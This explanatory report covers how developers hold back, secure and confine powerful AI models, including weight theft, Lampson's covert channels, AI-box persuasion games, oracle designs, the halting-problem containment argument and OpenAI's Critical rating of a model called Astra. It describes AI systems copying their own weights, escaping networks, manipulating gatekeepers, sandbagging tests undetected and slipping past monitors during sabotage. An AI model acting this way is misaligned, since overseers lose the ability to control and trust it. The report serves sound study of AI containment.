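# Holding back a powerful general AI: how to secure, confine and govern a system that is not released

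## What it means to hold back a capable AI

A held-back model is a trained AI model that its developer does not offer to the general public. It still counts as held back if the developer stores it, studies it, lets its own staff use it or gives a few chosen organisations access. The models at issue are the most capable general-purpose systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That breadth causes difficulty because the same ability can be used to help or to harm. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a bank's software can also help criminals find those flaws.

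As of late 2026, the leading AI companies are already holding back capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources in reporting that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies disagree over whether such models should ever be released. Anthropic had already said in April that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available.

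### A file, servers, tools and logs

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they also have computing power and know its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how to protect weights and reported that the files of the largest models take up terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is far cheaper, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for models of that time.

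A stored model is a file that does nothing until it is run. To use it, the developer loads it onto servers with specialised chips, often as many copies at once, and builds a system around it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI use inside the companies that build it, distinguishes the model from the AI system, which also includes the databases it can search and the prompts that frame each request. One of these prompts, the system prompt, is standing text that comes before everything a user types, so anyone who can edit it can redirect the system without changing the model's weights.

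What a model can do also depends on its tools. A model with no tools can only return text to the person who asked. If the same model has permission to run programs on company servers, it can change code, launch experiments or call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues sort these permissions roughly into reading, writing and executing, much as an operating system does. Containment means technical limits on what a running system can reach or affect, including networks, files and tools, so it does not protect against someone stealing the disk that holds the model.

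Finally, a running system can leave logs of the requests it receives, the answers it gives and the actions it takes through tools. The developer has to choose to collect these logs, and they help only if somebody reads them. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outside customers normally get metered and logged access through a fixed interface, whereas staff can sometimes change the system prompt, the behavioural guidelines and the connections to other tools.

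### Five stages of exposure

Deployment is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Most of these levels distinguish between kinds of public access. For a held-back model, the differences that matter lie largely within "fully closed", since a model that no outsider can use may be stored unused or used daily by every employee. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes a related distinction for released systems, between a system that is available and one that people can use in practice. This section distinguishes five stages.

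At the lowest level, the developer stores the model but does not run it, so nobody can query it and it cannot act. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* still treats storage itself as a possible security threat. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, points out that closing a public service ends the risk from outside users and stopping internal use ends the risk from that use, but stopping training leaves behind a file that someone can steal.

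The next stage is a model that runs only in training and tests. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training software adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. The model is therefore already acting, sometimes with tools, before anyone puts it to use. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a technology news report, OpenAI now requires its frontier training environments to be cut off from the internet, which contains the model before it has any users.

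Internal deployment begins when the organisation that built the model uses it for real work. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development by whether the system is operational, "performing tasks, and generating value". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, compares the definitions in use and finds that Meta's covers only models exclusive to its own personnel, while another also allows for a few invited outside experts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead defines the term by the work, and includes models that carry out privileged tasks inside a lab. The choice of definition matters once a law or company policy attaches duties to the term.

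Internal deployment can last for weeks or for the whole life of the model, and its uses range from help with an email to large research projects that the system runs by itself. GPT-4 spent about six months inside OpenAI before its launch. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) worked out from Anthropic's own documents that Mythos Preview was in use at the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Access may extend to the whole company, chosen teams, a handful of executives, or other AI systems.

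At the fourth stage, the developer lets in selected outsiders, usually through structured access, where people use the model through a controlled service and never receive the weights. Shevlane explained in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that this lets the developer keep the copy, make rules, monitor use and cut off anyone who breaks them. The arrangement is called trusted access when the service offers capabilities that the public does not get to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In June 2026, OpenAI planned a temporary version of this, sharing GPT-5.6 with only a small group of partners at first (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

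The last stage, open to all, can mean offering a public service or releasing downloadable weights. A public service is still structured access, which the developer can withdraw. Once weights are available for download, the developer cannot recall them, and RAND notes that securing any particular copy then has no value.

One set of weights can also be at two stages at once. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sold the same underlying model that month as both Claude Fable 5.2, which was open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which had fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 was sold to organisations that passed a verification programme and to enterprise customers through a security product. In that case Anthropic holds back a set of the model's abilities, and how well it does so depends on how hard the public version's safeguards are to get around.

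### Four dangers

Theft of the weights is the most obvious danger. A thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring or rules, and can retrain it to remove any built-in safety behaviour. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service, an employee, or conceivably the system itself, if it has permission to copy its weights to another machine.

Misuse by users means that someone with legitimate access, including an employee, uses the model to do harm, such as attacking a computer network or working towards a biological weapon. Harmful action by the system occurs without anyone asking for it. For example, the system might interfere with a test, sabotage the training of its successor or break out of its permitted network while pursuing a task.

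Abuse by whoever holds the model is the hardest of the four to place on a list of security threats, because the holder usually writes the list. METR doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Stix and colleagues go further and describe a company that secretly builds up economic and political power. They argue this from incentives, and the closest example in their study is minor. xAI's public chatbot Grok 3 reportedly ran for a time under a system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The danger still needs its own heading, because access lists and logs can catch an employee who breaks the rules but do little against an owner who can rewrite the rules and switch off the logs.

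Delaney and colleagues instead consider two sources of threat, AI misbehaviour and insiders, and ask whether each has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Their scheme helps explain why much of the practical work of protection goes into removing opportunity. A model that a developer holds back for its dangerous abilities has the means by definition, and its motive, or whatever plays that part in a machine, is difficult to measure.

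| Stage | Theft of the weights | Misuse by users | Harmful action by the system | Abuse by the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, not run | Present: anyone who reaches the file can copy it | None without a stolen copy | None while nothing runs | Latent: the holder can start the model at any time |
| Training and tests only | Present, with more machines and staff near the weights | Limited to researchers and testers | Possible inside the training environment, and beyond it if containment fails | Possible, and few people know the model exists |
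| Used inside the developer | Present, with working copies on many servers | Employees, sometimes with reduced safeguards | High: the system may reach code, research and training runs | High: the holder alone has the ability, and outsiders cannot see its use |
| Selected outsiders | Much as before if the weights stay put | Approved customers, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Extends to the customers' own systems | Partly visible, but the holder picks who benefits |
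| Open to all | Much as before for a service; nothing left to steal if the weights are public | Anyone | Wherever users connect it | Lower for this model; the holder may keep a stronger one |
| Main protection | Security for the weights, which RAND grades from SL1 to SL5 | Structured and trusted access, refusals, monitoring | Containment, testing, monitoring, the means to stop it | Divided authority inside, inspection and law from outside |

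Only the risk of misuse by users rises steadily down the table. The risk of theft depends more on the quality of the security and the model's value. Delaney and colleagues largely set aside outside hackers because an internally deployed model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. But Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, stress that internal systems may be well ahead of anything public, which makes them a prime target, and that current defences are probably too weak against attackers as capable as nation-states.

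Harmful action and abuse by the holder are already serious risks in the middle rows, where the model is used internally, though a newspaper reader might think this stage is safe. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often run internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and give internal systems powers that no customer's chatbot would get. There is a case for this, since employees are known to the company and work in an environment it controls, and researchers need to see what a model can do without its filters. The extent of the practice is less clear. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had no public evidence of what permissions internal systems had. A year later, Delaney and colleagues cited Anthropic's account of running helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview in safety tests, but this doesn't show what ordinary staff use day to day. An Anthropic spokesperson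 told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Why a developer would keep it at all

If merely storing a model creates a risk of theft, a developer that thinks the model is too dangerous to sell could end that risk by deleting the file, so the developer needs a reason to keep it.

One reason to keep an unreleased model rather than delete it is its use in research. Stix and colleagues expect advanced systems to be most valuable for automating the work of an AI company's own researchers, its scarcest labour, and they suggest that income from selling access could become small by comparison. A company that kept such a model private would benefit from that work and also prevent competitors from using the model to catch up. Deleting the model would also rule out further safety tests on it. Anthropic, for instance, gave a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to participants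 in a virology trial and compared them with people who had an older model or none.

Defence is the reason that sounds best in public. A system that finds unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers lets the makers of that software repair them before attackers can exploit them, provided that the makers have access to the system and the attackers do not. The same reasoning applies to medicine or materials, where, as Shevlane points out, withholding a model means forgoing its benefits. He adds that outside researchers cannot help make a model safe if they cannot study it, a drawback that developers may overlook.

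A company that has paid to train a model has a commercial reason to keep it. It can recover some of the money through narrow products, or wait until its safeguards improve and sell the model then. It would also gain less from deleting the model than it might appear, since it would still own the data, code and computing power to train it again.

The remaining reason to hold a model back rather than delete it is the fear that others will soon have one as capable. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put models with downloadable weights less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing such models in tiers, puts the gap at only a few months. If that holds, deleting a model delays the spread of its abilities only briefly and gives up the chance to prepare. Holding it back gives the same delay and allows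 that time to be used for preparation. The argument is good for cyber defence, where a repaired flaw stays repaired. It is weaker as a general reason for keeping models, because a gap in overall performance does not show when a particular dangerous ability will spread, and because the companies that make the argument profit from keeping the model.

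## Whether a more capable system can be confined

Holding back a model gains time only if the model stays within the limits its developer has set. Computer scientists studied this problem decades before anyone had a dangerous AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except the one that called it. In his commercial example, a customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns, and wants to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner.

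### Lampson's confinement problem

Some of the leaks Lampson listed are crude, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can open later. Others are harder to spot. The program could encode data in the amount it charges, because the owner has to receive a copy of the bill. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of path, which nobody meant to carry information, a covert channel. Noise may make a covert channel very slow but does not close it, because a suitable code gets the message through as long as the program has even a faint effect on the machine. The customer will probably never find out about a leak because, unlike a wrong answer, it leaves no evidence.

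Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. He also proposed masking to stop leaks through the bill and the covert channels. The customer fixes the bill and the pattern of load on the machine in advance, and the operating system makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. A customer who finds this too inefficient can settle for an upper bound on how much leaks. Lecture notes from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". The notes trace the problem to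 shared hardware, which also makes computers efficient.

Lampson treated confinement as a constraint on any running program, so his rules don't depend on knowing what the program will do. But they require finding every channel through which the program could leak information, and he doubted that any rigorous method could do that in a system of even moderate complexity. The containment failures of 2026 made this a practical concern. Lampson listed only the leaks he could think of, and a more capable program might find others.

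Lampson's definition also lets the program send anything to its caller, which becomes dangerous when the program is a capable AI and the caller is a person. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets a wider task for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as able as people across a wide range of fields. Containment must stop the system from tampering with its surroundings without permission, and it must also protect the integrity of what testers observe, which Lampson's customer did not have to worry about. A system that can falsify its own test results defeats much of the purpose of confining it, even if it never escapes.

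### Talking to the gatekeeper

The best-known attempt to test the person guarding a confined AI is a role-playing game. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran it in 2002 to answer people who said they could always refuse to release a boxed AI. He played the AI and the doubter played the gatekeeper, and they typed to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the March game against Nathan Russell and $20 in the July game against David McFadzean.

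Those two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller set. The AI's player may lie, plead or threaten within the story, but may not offer real money or arrange real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count, because the gatekeeper has to release it voluntarily. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can announce that the cure has arrived, and this counts as true within the game.

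Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out and refused to explain how. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) reports a high success rate for the AI's side in informal experiments of this kind. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a later player's account of letting the AI out. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage claims one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage then rewrote the rules, which makes later games harder to compare with the originals.

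Yudkowsky called the results of these games "strictly anecdotal evidence". He defended keeping the transcripts secret by arguing that sceptics who read one would tell themselves that they would have resisted. But without transcripts, nobody can check whether a real AI could use the winning argument. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have conceded after accepting that a publicised defeat would make people take the danger seriously, which would be no reason to release a real system. The games are also few, the players volunteer, and a two-hour refusal is less likely to be reported, so the reported success rate may well be too high.

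The set-up is unrealistic in ways that could understate or overstate the risk. A human plays the AI, so the games don't test what a more persuasive system could achieve. But the gatekeeper has sole authority and may not consult friends or walk away, whereas a developer could require several people to agree or cut the conversation short. Yudkowsky suggested committee versions but said he lacked the time to run them. The games weaken the claim that a person can always just say no, but they don't provide a failure rate for an organisation with sensible procedures.

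### Systems that only answer questions

If open conversation with the system is risky, one response is to restrict it to answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined such a system, called an Oracle AI, which takes no other action in the world, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* sets out one objection, that answering well is already a kind of goal-seeking. An oracle could believe very many things, few of them correct, so some process inside it has to search for the correct ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes one way this can go wrong. An oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true, and left free to choose the wording, may pick wording that makes its prediction self-fulfilling.

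*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises Nick Bostrom's division of possible safeguards into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by boxing it in, running it on inferior hardware or data, setting tripwires that shut it down, or making it depend on rewards that humans control. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, for example by programming ethical rules into it or teaching it to stay within modest bounds. Both can fail badly. If a box blocks every signal, nobody can benefit from the system inside. A system with the goal of maximising happiness might conclude that the most efficient method is to destroy life on Earth and run fast simulations of happy thoughts.

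Armstrong and O'Rourke developed two oracle designs, one that relies mainly on limiting capability and another that relies on motive. They chose pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it, and release earns it the highest possible reward. They made one assumption that greatly favours the designers, that the oracle can affect the outside world only through its answers. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can word its answers freely will always give one that gets it released.

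### Choosing from a fixed list

In the low-bandwidth oracle, people write a list of answers they believe to be safe, and the system picks one. The answer that would free the system is not on the list, so the system cannot give it, however strongly it prefers that answer. With n answers on the list, each reply carries at most log₂(n) bits of information. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, and a choice among 1,024 answers carries at most ten bits, little more than a single typed character.

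Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle which of n shares will do best over the coming week. The reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week, so the best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Each reward must be settled before the next question is asked, and the oracle must aim only for the reward on the current question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several replies that each look harmless.

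Splitting one question between two oracles creates the same problem. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits, or 32 options, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the remaining five. Together, the two oracles can express all 32 × 32 = 1,024 ten-bit messages, including any that would have failed a safety check. This is safe only if people can verify the first half, give the first oracle its reward and shut it down before they consult the second.

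The bits also add up over time. A thousand ten-bit replies carry 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of plain text, enough for a long paragraph of instructions. The limit of log₂(n) holds only if nothing else about the reply varies. If the system can choose among eight distinguishable delays before it answers, each reply carries up to three more bits. The timing is then a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and sending every reply after the same delay would be a form of his masking.

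With this format, people can get only answers they were able to list beforehand. If a held-back model is good at finding flaws in software, engineers could number 1,024 pieces of a program, ask which one holds the worst flaw and inspect that piece themselves. They could not ask for the repair, or for an explanation of how an attacker would get in. The format suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke extend it somewhat, to the question of which research project to fund. The funder backs the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and rewards the oracle for the difference in results.

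A system's answer can still bring about what it predicts, because people read it and act on it. For example, if the system names a share that will rise, people may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer would stay the same if it were published. Even a one-bit answer can have a large effect, such as when a general asks whether to attack.

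### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length. Before anyone reads an answer, the software randomly chooses whether to show it to people or hide it permanently. Usually it shows the answer, but only after shutting the oracle down with a reward of zero. Occasionally it hides the answer, and an automatic scorer waits for the event in question, compares the outcome with the hidden answer and sets the reward accordingly.

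Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity people want to know, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for stating the true expected value. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The oracle gets no reward for an answer that persuades readers to open the box, because people see answers only when I is 0. It can raise its expected reward only by being accurate when the answer is erased. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer, and in that case the answer cannot influence F.

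They tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. When the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast therefore earned 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the public ones, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw its forecasts. A forecaster that aimed to match the published result would have made a self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

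The design gives readers long answers without rewarding the system for manipulating them, but it limits the kinds of question they can ask. The scorer has to measure the outcome automatically and resist manipulation. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is erased. In those rounds people also have to do without the answer, and they must not put the question to a second oracle, since the first might anticipate this and predict a world that the second has influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imagined world the system plans with. Operators then lose no answers, but the safeguard depends on the system's planning instead of on a real erasure.

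A more serious weakness is the assumption that reward is the oracle's only aim. If training has left it with some other aim, a reward of zero for answers that people read will not deter it from manipulating the readers. Limiting it to a fixed list of answers would still work, at least for a single reply, because that safeguard doesn't depend on the system's aims.

### The argument from the halting problem

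Alfonseca and colleagues are much more pessimistic, arguing that total containment of a superintelligence, a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

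1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker, which takes any program and any input and always establishes, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T, which only calculates and touches nothing outside itself. Build a larger program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms humans.
3. The larger program harms humans if T stops, and otherwise does not.
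4. Running the checker on the larger program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since this works for every T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. No such checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as input. On that assumption, judging the machine is as hard as judging all programs. They also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends the result to any property that some programs have and others lack. Superintelligence is one such property, so people might not even be able to tell that a superintelligent machine had arrived. The Max Planck Society presented the work to the public under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

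The proof is valid, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had considered such restrictions and argued that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software behaves as intended, works only for narrow classes of program such as train scheduling, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so narrow. This part of the dispute is about how far a system can be restricted and still be useful, which computability theory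 does not settle.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, used the "busy beaver" problem as an illustration. The problem concerns very simple abstract computers called Turing machines. A five-state machine follows a table of just ten rules, yet about 40 such machines had resisted every attempt to prove that they run for ever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled them all. With the help of proof-checking software, the researchers determined whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops, and showed that the longest run before stopping is 47,176,870 steps. Because no single method can determine whether every possible Turing machine stops, they wrote many specialised ones, and 13 machines still needed individual proofs.

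That result supports CSER's distinction, but it gives little reason to expect that a large AI can be verified. The effort involved hundreds of people and concerned machines with only ten rules each. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is false. Even a small, specific program can be impossible to predict at present, and a frontier model is vastly larger. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

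The more important gap is that Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks its harmful actions and permits the rest, so the controller has to predict which actions are harmful. Lampson's total isolation requires no such prediction, and it confines a program whether or not the program ever stops. An operator who switches off every program after an hour does not need to solve the halting problem either. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows a cautious one that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe, though this would block many harmless programs too. In the 2021 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

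In an interview with Synced (Yuan, 2021), Alfonseca extended his pessimism to AGI by asking whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. Humans can't be, yet prisons hold most of their inmates without predicting what they will do. But guards are roughly as clever as inmates, which would not be true of people confining a more capable AI.

### A temporary aid or a false assurance

Most people in this debate agree that no box will hold an arbitrarily capable system that also does a full range of useful work, but they disagree about whether a weaker box is worth building. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy think it is. They accept that the measures others proposed for superintelligent systems seem too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt, but argue that lighter ones could still reduce the risks while an AGI is in development. Starting early would let researchers fit containment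 into their normal work and check it without needing it to be perfect on the first try. They see the box as a temporary measure that limits the damage from mistakes while people study the system and learn whether they can trust it.

The first objection to confinement concerns what happens when that study ends. Yudkowsky's imagined optimist proposes to keep the AI sealed "until we were convinced it was safe", and a critic replies that a system smarter than humans would do the convincing. Good behaviour inside the box is weak evidence of safety if a system that wanted to get out would behave the same way. Yampolskiy, despite his work on containment, concluded in 2012 that nobody should let an AI out of its box under any circumstances. Another worry is that the field is immature. In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, a critical review of AGI containment, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018)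 judged the language for describing such systems too undeveloped to support a practical application. A developer that overrates its box may also run a more dangerous model, or give a model more tools, than it would without one.

The argument for confinement as a temporary aid is stronger where the limits are mechanical and people can check the work, as when engineers inspect a flaw that an oracle has pointed out. It is weaker where safety depends on a person's judgement of what the system tells them, because that judgement becomes less reliable as the system gets better at persuasion. Most of the uses that justify keeping a powerful model, such as automated research and software repair, require long answers and access to tools, so they push a developer towards relying on that judgement. None of these works measures how capable a system has to be before a given box stops holding it, so a developer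 that moves its next model into the same box is guessing that the box will hold.

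## Deciding to hold a model back

Developers cannot be sure that confinement will work, so they start with the model's abilities, which they can partly measure. They test it for dangerous abilities and compare the results with a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections. Then they judge whether their safeguards are good enough, choose who may use the model and record who made the decision.

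In 2019 OpenAI held back a model without any published threshold for doing so. In February it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in steps and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model or to release it later.

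Companies now publish their rules for holding a model back before they need to apply them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's work in 2023 and counts twelve such policies. OpenAI's is a useful one to study because the company applied it, largely in public, to a model called Astra in August and September 2026.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be measurable and new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Political persuasion does not meet these criteria,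 so OpenAI handles it outside the framework.

The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. They use its highest settings, the best available supporting software and, where necessary, a variant that almost never refuses. Automated tests come first, each with a preset score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The company can then order slower work, such as attacks by human experts or a trial in a biology laboratory. It treats each round of tests as a lower bound on the model's ability, because somebody may later find a better way to use it.

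OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that, when the browser opened a web file, broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

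### High and Critical

OpenAI compares such results with two levels of ability, High and Critical. A High ability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical ability creates a new kind of route to such harm.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
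| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carries out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

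In practice, OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in when protection has to start. For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before release. High cyber ability also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model is already dangerous while only staff are using it, so the safeguards against severe harm must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the model.

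In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what protections a Critical model would need. It promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them, and it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's handling of Astra tested that promise. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, but let other work continue. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as still in progress that day. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated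 Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on suspicion. A developer that waits for proof of a dangerous ability will keep using the model unprotected while it gathers that proof. But OpenAI had set the threshold in advance without setting the matching protections, so it decided what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release. It may have chosen a good standard, but it had not written one before it knew what compliance would involve, so outsiders have no earlier standard to compare it with.

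### Are the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI considers two ways a model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to, or the model could be misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. For each planned deployment, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each to specific protections, gives evidence of how well those protections work and estimates the remaining risk.

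If the concern is malicious users, a developer can try to show that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the concern is a misaligned model, the developer can try to show that the model cannot act by itself, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the access to do damage.

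Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch about one request in twelve. In July, OpenAI's agents (models working through tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. To test for misaligned behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and added nearby security infrastructure as bait, which the model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

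Some of the other findings were less favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a fair point about how likely the behaviour is, but OpenAI meant monitoring to be the second layer of defence in case alignment failed, and a misaligned model is the most likely to try to evade it. The case for release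 therefore depended heavily on evidence that Astra would behave well.

### Who may use it, and who decides

Two models can have the same rating but different rules about who may use them. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it broadly, but at first limited its advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI offered this model only to selected, vetted customers. OpenAI relied on refusals and monitoring to keep Astra's dangerous ability from the public. GPT-6 Cyber is meant to use that ability, so OpenAI had to rely on choosing its users.

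Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the test results and safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The people who recommend and decide all work for the company that wants to sell the model.

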